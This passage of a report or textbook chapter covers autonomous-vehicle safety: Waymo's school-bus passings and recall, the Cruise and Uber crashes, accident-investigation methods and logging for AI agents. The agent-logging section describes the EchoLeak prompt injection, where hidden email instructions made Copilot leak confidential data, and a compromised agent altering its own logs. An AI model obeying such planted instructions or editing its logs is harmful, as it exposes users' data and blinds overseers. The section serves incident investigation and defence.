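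An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

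This assistant supplied a fact about the street rather than suggesting an action, and so became part of the car's perception process. A description that lists the cameras and the vision model under "sensing" and the assistants under "staff" would hide this. An analyst would want to check the assistant as they would a sensor, by asking how much of the street the assistant could see, how sharp and recent the picture was, and how often such answers are wrong. The NTSB has not yet said why the assistant answered "No".

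The wording of the question may matter too, because "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. Two separate questions, each with the option "I can't tell", would preserve more information, and the car could stay where it was unless both answers were clear. The company could also ask a second assistant, though this would add to the kind of backlog that stranded its cars in San Francisco.

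A small error rate among assistants can limit what better software achieves. In a hypothetical fleet, cars ask for help at one stopped bus in 20, and assistants wrongly answer "No" to one question in 100. Cars will then drive past one stopped bus in 2,000 because of these wrong answers, however well the software obeys the signals it recognises. If the company hires assistants in a hurry and their error rate doubles, the number of buses passed this way also doubles, even though the software version is the same.

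The assistant's role also makes it harder to tell whether the fix worked. According to Waymo's recall report, the new software no longer puts getting out of the way ahead of waiting for a school bus with active signals. That rule may be of little use when an assistant has just told the car that there are no active signals. The passing on 12 January could therefore have resulted from a second problem that the November update did not address. The two problems need different repairs, even though they would look the same to someone at the bus stop.

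### What the bus cameras could settle

The bus on East Oltorf Street had cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. With such cameras, the school district could check Waymo's claims without the company's data. By the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, the district had documented 23 passings, according to Education Week (2026), and a spokesperson said they had continued after the recall. Waymo's account of its fix established what the company had installed and when, but not whether the cars now waited for buses.

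The district's evidence also reached the regulator. An NHTSA official wrote to Waymo on 24 November about the district's letter and asked whether the company had a software fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo had finished installing one a week earlier.

Waymo's internal monitoring found the passing of 22 September, which did not lead to a citation. But a company's count can depend on the same judgement that was wrong on the street. If a car's log records "no active signals" because an assistant said so, a search for cars that passed active school buses may not find that case. Bus cameras avoid this error, but they cover only the buses that carry them, and somebody has to review the pictures.

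Comparing two incomplete lists can give a rough estimate of how many events both missed. Suppose a company's monitoring finds 20 passings and the bus cameras find 15, with ten on both lists. The company found ten of the cameras' 15, or two-thirds. If it found the same share of all passings, there were about 30. The two lists together contain 25 different passings, so about five are on neither. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if the same conditions hide passings from both, as when heavy rain obscures the view from the car and the bus.

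Outside evidence is most useful when an analyst can match it with the operator's records. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 3 December, requests the details that would make this possible. For each incident, Waymo had to give the time, place, software version, any contact with remote assistance and how the company first learned of the incident. NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn a count of passings into a rate.

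### A majority after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to assess whether the recall's remedy was adequate. The agency wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified in its earlier inquiry took place after 17 November 2025, and the query will also assess what caused these later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March 2026".

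Many readers will take "a majority after the fix" to mean that the fix failed. The word "majority" describes a count, though, and a count also depends on how many buses the cars met, how long people watched and how many passings came to light. These invented figures show a count that rises while the rate falls:

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| School weeks observed | 10 | 40 |
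| Stopped buses met per week | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Stopped buses met in total | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Passings | 20 | 50 |
| Passings per 1,000 stopped buses | 2 | 0.5 |

Here 71% of the passings come after the fix, although a car is only a quarter as likely to pass any given bus.

The real dates allow a similar calculation. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the fix, and NHTSA opened the query nearly 51 weeks later. If schools were open for 36 of those 51 weeks and nothing else changed, a fix that had no effect would leave 80% of the incidents in the later period. A fix that prevented two-thirds of the later incidents would still leave a majority, 57%, in that period. The estimate is rough because NHTSA has not published the date on which its count ends, and some of the earlier incidents may not have involved the August release at all.

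Waymo's fleet was probably larger in the later period. Its December 2025 recall covered 3,067 vehicles and one in 2026 covered 3,871, although the two recalls define the affected cars differently. Publicity may also have led people to report school bus passings they would once have ignored. Outsiders cannot correct for any of this because NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

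The public figures from Austin suggest that the fix helped. The district's count rose by only four in about nine weeks, from 19 on 20 November to 23 in late January, compared with 1.5 a week before. Those weeks include the Christmas holidays, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. The figures also show how little of NHTSA's evidence is public. The district already knew of 16 passings by 18 November, so most of the 23 came before or around the end of the installation. The agency's majority must therefore depend largely on incidents from later months, from other cities or from records that only Waymo and the regulator have.

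Like the regulator's statement, Waymo's reply is weak because it gives a count without a rate. The company's figure includes a passing only if someone recorded it, reviewed it and issued a citation, and schools close for much of the summer. If no passing occurs in n independent encounters, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. That limit is one in 100 for 300 encounters and one in 10,000 for 30,000, but Waymo's statement did not give n. The NTSB is also looking into a passing on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

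In December, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, made the stronger claim to KSAT that the November updates had made the company's cars better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025). This may well be true, as five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were not Waymo's. But checking the claim would require the rates at which Waymo's cars and human drivers pass stopped school buses, measured on the same streets by the same cameras.

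A lower rate would not prove that the remedy was adequate either. In the invented example, cars still pass 50 buses after the fix. Showing that cars now pass buses less often requires a rate, but a single confirmed passing disproves the claim that they always wait. NHTSA's query covers causes as well as adequacy, so answering it would require sorting the later incidents by cause and software version. Waymo updates its software regularly, so a car that passed a bus in March may have had a different version in November. Ecolo Auto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* reports that the company supports further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. The query was still open in the second half of November 2026.

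### Deciding in advance when to stop

In its letter of 20 November, the Austin school district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to the district's police chief. Stopping during those hours would have prevented the passing on 12 January, which took place at 7:55 a.m.

The halt would also have closed the service for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Peña said that Waymo's cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. If that is right, and passengers had gone back to ordinary cars and taxis, the halt might have put more children at risk than it protected. This is a serious argument, but a full halt and normal service were not the only options. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points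 out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. It could also have made the cars wait until the bus had driven away, whatever an assistant said, or kept them off streets with bus stops during those hours.

Keeping cars off certain streets at certain hours would narrow the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes another case in which the company narrowed this domain quickly, after its cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways. After six such events in Phoenix in April 2026, the company restricted freeway driving until it had put new precautions in place. On 18 May, seven cars entered construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area. The next day, the company imposed new restrictions until it had found and dealt with the root causes. It began installing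 new software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

The recall reports do not explain why Waymo restricted its service in one case and not in the other. Waymo could sensibly have treated the cases differently because a crash at freeway speed is likely to be worse, and cars that avoid freeways can still carry passengers on other streets. Koopman asks what criteria should decide whether a company stands down or carries on. That question is difficult to answer fairly once the incidents have begun, because by then the company knows what it would lose under each answer. A company that sets its criteria beforehand might decide that if one of its cars passes a stopped school bus after a fix is complete, it will keep its cars away from bus stops during school hours.

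It also needs criteria for starting again. Waymo's precautions after Phoenix did not prevent the events in the Bay Area a month later. Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* questions how well the company validates its quick fixes. Track tests can show that a car waits for a bus in situations the engineers anticipated, but evidence from real streets takes longer to collect. By the rule of three for a count of zero, showing that cars pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped buses requires 30,000 encounters without a single pass. A fleet that meets 2,500 stopped buses a week would need 12 weeks. It could collect that evidence with a safety driver in each car, ready to brake.

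## Investigating an accident

An operator that keeps its description up to date will still have accidents. An investigation can show where the description was wrong, but the evidence is usually split between several organisations. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her. Remote staff had live video within five seconds, but the company's crisis team did not realise until 3:45 the next morning that the car had dragged her.

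An investigator can work through five steps:

1. Secure records from every organisation involved.
2. Merge them into one timeline.
3. Reconstruct what each person could know, and what information each machine had, at each moment.
4. Find the controls that were missing or ineffective.
5. Decide where to stop looking for causes, and give the reason.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response to the crash. The firm's report included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the timelines scattered through the report and the analysis.

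The pedestrian was crossing against the signal. She had passed in front of the Cruise car when oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the next lane. A Nissan hit her there, and its driver fled.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps onto the crossing. The Cruise car is doing 5.5 mph and accelerating |
| −4.8 | The paths that the software predicts for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
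| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands steering and braking |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants in Arizona connect to its video and sound |
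| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The car more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian spent crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to deal with anything unexpected. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with California's rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian on a crossing must slow down. A lawyer could dispute this, because the rule also allows other action to keep the pedestrian safe.

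The Nissan hit the pedestrian in view of the Cruise car's cameras. Within a second the software had lost continuous track of her, and after that it identified her as a pedestrian only intermittently. It eventually braked because something was in the road ahead, but it had not identified what. According to Exponent, the car would have avoided her if it had braked when she entered the lane. The software sent the brake command 0.53 seconds later, when the car had already covered about 14 of the 21.5 feet.

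At the moment of impact, the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over a twentieth of a second after the car had stopped. An error in its map also contributed to this decision. Pulling over was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash, but it increased the danger because a person was under the car.

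The car dragged her at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because her body was making a wheel slip, which it registered as abnormal motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the crash is a severe example of functional insufficiency.

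### Securing the records and merging the timelines

The remote assistants, who were contractors in Arizona, had evidence, as did the contractors who went to the scene and the crisis team, which was mainly in San Francisco. So did the fire department, the police and the bystander who called 911. An investigator needs all of it, including the messages people exchanged and the exact software and map the car was using. Koopman found no mention of a methodical way to preserve such evidence beyond downloading data from the vehicle.

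An investigator's conclusions can depend on which recording they see. Within seconds of the crash, the car sent the assistants a 3-second clip that showed only the collision. About three minutes later it sent a 14-second clip, which also left out the dragging. Both clips were genuine, but someone who saw only these clips could have concluded that the car hit the pedestrian and then stayed where it was.

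Investigators also rely on people's memories, and can lose access to the people who hold them. Cruise cut 24% of its workforce after the crash. Smith's *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* notes that Quinn Emanuel could not interview some employees and contractors, partly because of these cuts. The law firm did not consider the missing interviews essential, but investigators can avoid the problem by taking statements in the first few days.

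Investigators need to check every clock before merging the records. Suppose a car's log shows that it restarted at 9:29:11.8, and a remote centre's log shows that an assistant connected at 9:29:11.0. The assistant seems to have had 0.8 seconds to prevent the restart. But if the centre's clock runs 2.5 seconds slow, she actually connected 1.7 seconds after the restart. An investigator who didn't check the clocks would wrongly blame her for failing to prevent it.

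A merged timeline can also expose contradictions. In one place Exponent describes the car's response to the wheel slip as an "immediate stop", but the timeline shows the car moving for another three seconds. Elsewhere in the same analysis, Exponent describes it as a gradual slowing. Where the records don't establish an exact time, the timeline should give a range. The Nissan, for instance, came to rest between 0.2 seconds before the Cruise car's impact and 0.4 seconds after it.

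### What each of them could know

Anyone who reads a merged timeline knows more than the people in it did. To judge their decisions fairly, an investigator has to take away everything that they could not yet have seen. For the Cruise crash, that gives roughly this picture:

| Who or what | When | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | 1.8 seconds after impact | A pedestrian close by until just before the impact, a false diagnosis, a camera view of her legs |
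| Remote assistants | Within 5 seconds | Slightly delayed video and sound of the impact and of the car pulling over |
| Fire crew | About 8 minutes | A badly injured woman under the car, but no first-hand knowledge of the Nissan's part |
| Contractors at the scene | 10:17 p.m. | Blood and skin on the road, and signs that the car had moved after the crash |
| Crisis team | 3:45 a.m. | Recordings that showed the car moving forward with her underneath |

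Koopman writes that the remote assistants seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. This is a reasonable inference. The assistants described seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, hearing the bumps and watching the car pull over, but this doesn't prove they understood she was still beneath it. At 9:49 p.m. Cruise classed the event as a minor collision, based on what the remote assistance centre had reported, and nobody has explained why.

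Quinn Emanuel found that no Cruise "employee" had accessed the crucial data before 3:45 a.m. Koopman points out that readers can easily misunderstand this, because the assistants were contractors. The finding may be correct even though people working for Cruise had watched the car move in real time. A table like the one above should therefore include everyone who does a job in the system, whoever employs them.

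For several hours, Cruise and the fire department each knew only part of what had happened. The fire department spoke publicly about a pedestrian pinned under a robotaxi, but it had not seen the Nissan hit her. Cruise's managers knew about the Nissan but not yet about the dragging. They thought the coverage was unfair and spent much of the night trying to correct it. If the two had spoken by phone early on, both could have learned the whole sequence.

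According to Koopman, Exponent shifts its standard of comparison, likening the car to a very skilled robot when it accelerates towards a pedestrian and to an ordinary human driver when it brakes late. An investigator can avoid this by choosing a standard before assessing the evidence. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

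### Finding the missing controls

Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both excluded safety engineering and operational safety practices from their scope. Quinn Emanuel concentrated on whether Cruise had complied with regulators' rules and who had told them what. Its report is detailed on those questions, but a reader has to work out from the facts which safeguards should have prevented the harm:

| Control | What happened |
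|---|---|
| Slowing for a pedestrian on the crossing | Missing: the software relied on its prediction |
| Diagnosing the impact | Ineffective: the lidar's view was blocked |
| Waiting for a person's approval before moving again | Missing |
| Stopping after abnormal motion | Partly effective: 20 feet instead of up to 100 |
| Calling the emergency services | No sign that Cruise or its contractors did so |
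| Following the crisis playbook | Ineffective: staff found it too laborious |
| Passing the assistants' observations to the crisis team | Missing or ineffective, and unexplained |

The third row suggests the simplest remedy, which is for the car to wait after every impact until an assistant has checked around and under it. This would sometimes block traffic unnecessarily. Robotaxis that blocked streets had already brought Cruise heavy criticism, and Koopman suspects that this influenced the design. But a fleet with 200 impacts a year and a one-minute wait after each would block a lane for only a little over three hours a year in total. The main difficulty is that the car has to recognise the impact, which this one did.

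Koopman also argues that Cruise had removed safety drivers too early, and that a person in the car could have been expected to notice the pedestrian and intervene. This is plausible for the dragging, when the car had already hit someone, but less certain for the collision, because the Uber car in the 2018 Tempe crash hit a pedestrian even though it had a safety driver.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

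On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road away from any marked crossing. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but lost her path history each time it reclassified her. Uber had also not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings.

The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's one-second pause then delayed any emergency action, and the operator got no alert until the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact. The software could not brake hard at that point, because Uber relied on the operator to do so. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which would probably have prevented a fatal collision. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

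To estimate roughly how much the pause could matter, suppose the car was travelling at a steady 39 mph, and its brakes needed 0.2 seconds to take hold and then slowed it by 7 metres per second every second. Braking 1.2 seconds before the impact would have cut the car's speed when it reached her to about 17 mph and given her another 0.4 seconds to walk clear. If braking had started 0.2 seconds before the impact, the brakes would have taken hold only as the car hit her. Police calculated that she needed to walk 2.1 feet further to cross safely.

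Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, looked for causes beyond the car. He collected 48 public reports: 18 from the official investigation, seven from Uber and 23 from the press. He labelled every relevant fact in them, then repeatedly compared and combined the labels until a small set of concepts accounted for them all. The result was five domains of risk:

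| Domain | Where the risk comes from | Example at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the parts interact | Misclassification prevented path prediction, which in turn prevented early braking |
| Organisational | How people manage and supervise the work | Nobody routinely checked whether operators were paying attention |
| Technological | What the equipment can and cannot do | The car depended on experimental software for all emergency braking |
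| Epistemic | What people know about the system, and what they don't | Serious near misses reportedly waited days for a review |
| Cultural | Shared values and habits | Staff who thought the cars unsafe had no authority to stop testing |

Macrae's domains make it harder to overlook a whole class of causes, and he shows that they reinforce one another. For example, pressure to drive more autonomous miles reportedly influenced Uber's decision to put one operator in each car instead of two. But he based the framework on a single accident and calls it provisional. Several of the cultural findings depend on press interviews with current and former staff. It is also hard to know how many companies faced the same pressures without a fatal crash, so the list cannot show which factors made the most difference.

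### Three methods applied to the same facts

Established methods for investigating a whole system include CAST, AcciMap and FRAM, which are among the best known. Each method leads investigators to answer different questions, so the resulting accounts of the same event differ.

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is Leveson's method for investigating accidents. It uses the same kind of control structure as STPA, her method for finding hazards in advance. For each controller, the analyst asks what it was responsible for, what it did, what feedback it had, and why its action seemed sensible at the time. At Tempe, the operator was responsible for intervening but received no signal during the second when the software was suppressing its response. Uber's managers were responsible for keeping operators attentive. They had cameras on the operators but reviewed the footage only occasionally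 and kept no records of the reviews.

CAST is good at turning findings into recommendations because each missing command or signal belongs to a particular controller. However, it requires evidence about what managers and officials believed, which they may not want to provide. An analyst who draws only the control structure on the night of the crash could miss the changes that had weakened it over the previous months.

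Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, developed AcciMap in the 1990s. The analyst places decisions and events on levels, with government at the top, then regulators, company managers and staff, and the equipment and surroundings at the bottom. Arrows connect each event to its consequences. For Tempe, one chain could begin with the former Uber chief executive's fear that the company would not survive unless it was among the first to sell driverless rides. It would then lead to an internal target of a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018, and to a new standard of at most one "bad experience" per ride. Days after setting that standard, Uber reportedly restricted the software's emergency braking.

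A diagram like this shows commercial pressure and a missing brake together. It is less useful for events that happen within a second, such as the suppressed response. Its arrows can also look more certain than the evidence behind them, because an arrow based on an official measurement looks the same as one based on an anonymous employee's account unless the analyst marks the difference.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), devised by Erik Hollnagel, begins with normal work. The analyst lists the activities the system needs, such as "classify objects" and "watch the road", and describes each by its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. The analyst then asks how each activity varies from day to day, and how ordinary variations could combine into something dangerous. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe test circuit about 50,000 times. On most of those drives,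 a glance away from the road or an unstable classification did no harm, but on 18 March both happened together.

FRAM helps explain why people tolerated an arrangement that later killed someone. But it needs good evidence about uneventful days, and investigators usually collect evidence about the accident. It also doesn't readily show who should change something, and its diagrams can become very hard to read.

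The three methods treat even a single fact differently. In October 2017 Uber reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one:

| Method | How the change would appear |
|---|---|
| CAST | The remaining operator lost a colleague who could notice that she was not watching the road |
| AcciMap | A management decision, with commercial pressure above it and an unwatched road below |
| FRAM | Fewer people available for watching the road, so attention varies more |

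Published comparisons offer limited help in choosing a method. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, compared eight methods using the Uber crash. According to the version the RAC Foundation published in March 2019, the comparison relied on expert judgement. Experts can say which method gives a fuller or clearer account, but not whether its recommendations would prevent more deaths. That version also appeared eight months before the official investigation's final report.

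A small team could reasonably draw an AcciMap first, because it is quick and shows which organisations to contact, and then use CAST to decide who should change what. FRAM is worth the extra effort when an arrangement has worked thousands of times and nobody can say why it failed this time.

### Where the search for causes stops

Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigation has to stop somewhere. Rasmussen observed in 1990 that investigators rarely state their rule for stopping. He thought that in practice they stop when the information runs out, when they reach a familiar kind of abnormal event that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they reach something they know how to fix.

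Each of these rules could end the Tempe investigation at a different point. Investigators could stop at the distracted driver because that explanation is familiar, at the disabled Volvo brakes because they are easy to fix, or at the meetings at Uber because no public record of them exists. None of these points is the "real" cause any more than the others.

Where an investigation stops also depends on its purpose. Rasmussen noted that someone who wants to assign responsibility tends to stop at a person who made an error while in control of their actions. An engineer has no reason to stop there if a different design would have made the error harmless. Quinn Emanuel observed that the Cruise crash would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the pedestrian first. This is true, but a robotaxi company can't prevent other people from driving badly, so it has to keep looking for causes it can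 control.

Stopping is easier to defend if the investigator records the reason for each branch. For the Cruise crash, a reader of the public documents might write:

| Branch | Where it stops | Would knowing more change a recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| The Nissan | Its driver hit the pedestrian and fled | Not for Cruise, though it could for the police |
| The side-impact diagnosis | Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted | Yes, the details would help in fixing the software |
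| Classing the crash as minor | Nobody has explained it | Yes, it determines how to improve the handover |
| GM's influence | Quinn Emanuel's report says almost nothing about it | Possibly, since GM owned the company |

The last column applies the same test as for a system boundary, which is to continue until knowing more would no longer change what anyone does. In the Cruise case, three of the four branches stop too early by this test. Smith points out GM's absence in particular. Quinn Emanuel was working for both GM and Cruise, and its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. An investigator may have no power to go further, but should then say that the branch ends for lack of evidence.

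The choice of method affects the result in a similar way. In 2009 Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight manuals for accident investigators. All eight assumed that accidents result from chains of causes, sometimes complicated ones. The researchers concluded that investigators find the causes that their manual's model of accidents leads them to look for, a principle they called "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". A comparison of finished investigations would be stronger evidence than this study of manuals. Hollnagel had also devised a rival to the manuals' methods.

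Their later interviews with 22 Swedish investigators support the point more directly. Many investigations stopped at causes that already had a practical remedy. This saves effort, but a problem with no known remedy may then never appear in the statistics, so nobody has a reason to develop one. A partial solution is to have two people analyse the same evidence separately with different methods, and to investigate any cause that only one of them finds.

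### Whether system-wide explanations excuse individuals

Investigating whether the software, the managers, the state and the market all contributed to Herzberg's death does not excuse the operator's conduct, though some people will object that it seems to leave nobody in particular to blame. Records indicate that her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked away from the road 23 times in the last three minutes.

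The objection treats "responsible" as a word with a single meaning. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses, based on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

- Causal responsibility: being one of the causes of an event.
- Role responsibility: having the tasks and duties that come with a position.
- Legal liability: being open to a legal sanction.
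- Moral responsibility: being the author of an event, or deserving blame for it.

For the first sense, they suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the event. At Tempe, one such set might consist of a pedestrian in the road, an inattentive operator and a car that would not brake by itself. If any one of these had been missing, the other two would not have been enough, so all three are causes. The test doesn't rank them or show that all three deserve blame. Herzberg was crossing illegally, but few people would say that she was to blame for her death in the way that a negligent company might be.

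*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) applies these distinctions to the Tempe accident and lists causal contributions from the operator, Uber, the pedestrian, and the state and federal authorities. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil case out of court, so no court tested its liability. The paper uses the term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for a system she did not create and may not fully understand.

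They still regard the operator as blameworthy for failing to monitor the road, but they also hold Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture.

Their treatment of Uber's inadequate risk analysis is less convincing. They record only causal responsibility for it, because staff were under pressure and may not have acted voluntarily. That could excuse an engineer who was afraid to speak up, but hardly the company, whose leaders reportedly created much of the pressure.

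The Cruise case shows how a wider search can lead to more senior people. The company's first required report to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. One explanation was that a paralegal had drafted and filed it with little oversight, and an investigator looking for a culprit could have stopped there. But messages showed that the deputy general counsel and the communications director had both approved a draft that omitted the dragging. By the time of the first meetings with regulators, more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging. California's DMV, which said Cruise had not disclosed it, suspended the company's permits three weeks later.

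Investigators still have a practical reason to keep learning separate from punishment. People who expect blame for honest mistakes will report fewer of them. Ryan and colleagues recommend a "just culture", in which staff can report incidents without fear of unfair blame. Such a culture doesn't have to protect someone who deliberately misleads a regulator. Smith thinks the most egregious part of the affair was Cruise's failure to tell the public the whole truth, and much of his evidence comes from the system-wide account.

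### What to record when an AI agent is involved

A car's recorder can store video, speed and braking. AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, need different records. Suppose a robotaxi company uses an agent to sort crash reports, and a serious crash ends up labeled as minor. The agent may never have received the remote assistant's message, or may have misinterpreted it. Or the agent may have given the right answer and another program discarded it. The final label is the same in all three cases, so investigators can't tell from a log of final labels which one occurred.

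Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, match records to the causes they can help to identify. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, add records that matter when someone has attacked an agent, drawing on contributions from 23 experts. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that investigators also need to know about decisions in the organisation. Together, their proposals would give the robotaxi company a list like this:

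| Record | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received, including retrieved documents | Did the assistant's message reach it? |
| The model's written reasoning and its output | How did it treat the message? |
| Logs of the software around the model | Did a filter or another program remove anything? |
| Version numbers and a log of changes | Had an update altered its behaviour? |
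| The tools it used and their state before and after | What did it change in other systems? |
| Changes to its stored memory | Had an earlier task left false information behind? |
| The identity and permissions it used | On whose behalf was it acting? |
| Approvals and recorded assumptions about risk | Who allowed it to decide how serious a crash was? |

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording both what an agent's tools and autonomy allowed it to do and what it did. If a company designs an agent to ask for approval before closing a case, but staff later let it close cases by itself, the original design document will mislead the investigator. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so investigators can use it to find a possible explanation but not to prove one.

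Outsiders rarely have such records. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers discovered in 2025. An attacker could make the assistant disclose confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability, but the public accounts do not show whether the model mistook the instructions for a genuine request or recognised the difference and complied anyway. These failures may need different repairs, and without the logs nobody outside the company can judge whether the fix addressed the right one.

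Storing text is fairly cheap. If the company's agent handles 20,000 events a day, with 20 steps per event and 200 kilobytes of text per step, it produces 80 gigabytes a day, or about 15,000 gigabytes in six months. Short clips of raw sensor data for the same number of events could take 40 times as much space in a single day.

Reviewing the logs costs more. If an automatic check flags 1% of the 20,000 events and a person needs ten minutes for each, the reviews take 33 hours of work a day. Automatic checks also miss some problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company therefore also needs an easy way for passengers, assistants and fire crews to report problems.

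The privacy risk is harder to put a price on. The logs may contain the names, locations and injuries of people who never dealt with the company. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues point to research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data. A company that keeps its logs for longer can also lose more in a single breach.

Deleting logs early also has risks. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers an arrangement under which the companies stored nothing by default. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, although lawmakers have postponed the high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that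 even six months may be too short. If an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory in January and the company doesn't notice until August, the record of how it got there may already be gone.

One compromise is to delete most of the text after a few months but keep version numbers, permissions and changes to memory for several years. These take little space and contain less personal information, though the memory changes may still include some. After an incident, the company would stop deleting anything related to it. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage from the start for agents in riskier settings, such as those that can spend a user's money.

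The agent should also not have permission to edit its own logs, because, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, a compromised agent might alter them to hide what it did. They also describe an attacker who causes an incident to force a company to disclose its secrets in the resulting report, so they separate the evidence that a company keeps from the part it publishes. Cruise's redactions show how a company can misuse this separation. Smith notes that they hide even the number of cameras on the car from readers of the published analysis.

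## Setting the scope of an audit

An auditor who arrives before any accident has to choose what to examine, whereas an accident investigator can start from what went wrong. The auditor's choice largely determines what she can find. An audit is a check against stated criteria by someone with stated access and stated independence. Without criteria, two competent people could inspect the same traffic lights and disagree about whether they passed. Access determines which failures the auditor could have seen. Independence depends on who chose her, who pays her and who decides whether to publish her findings.

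An auditor and her client can set the scope in seven steps:

1. Fix the question that the audit should answer.
2. Name the unit to audit, with its version and location.
3. Choose the criteria, and record who wrote them.
4. State the period that the evidence covers.
5. List the evidence needed and the access the auditor will have.
6. Write down the exclusions and the reason for each.
7. List the changes that would end the result's validity.

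"Are the city's traffic lights safe?" is too broad a question for an audit. "Do pedestrians have enough time to cross at every junction?" is better, because an auditor could collect evidence that the answer is no. The operator's provenance records can supply much of the list of evidence to collect. The reasons for exclusions also matter. Readers should worry more if the auditor left out a supplier's data because the supplier refused to provide it than if she left out the power supply because another team checked it last month.

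The last step is necessary because an audit describes a system as it was on certain dates. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, has a mechanism for products that change after approval. The manufacturer sets out the changes it plans and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews this plan in advance. A city could do the same for its traffic lights. Its plan might permit retraining on new traffic counts from the same junctions, but require a fresh audit after the city installs a new type of camera or a supplier changes its calculations.

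### One traffic-signal controller at three scopes

Suppose a city buys a machine-learning controller for its 60 sets of traffic lights. The controller uses cameras and purchased speed data to decide how long each green light lasts. An auditor could examine the model alone, the product as installed, or the whole service.

| | Model | Installed product | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
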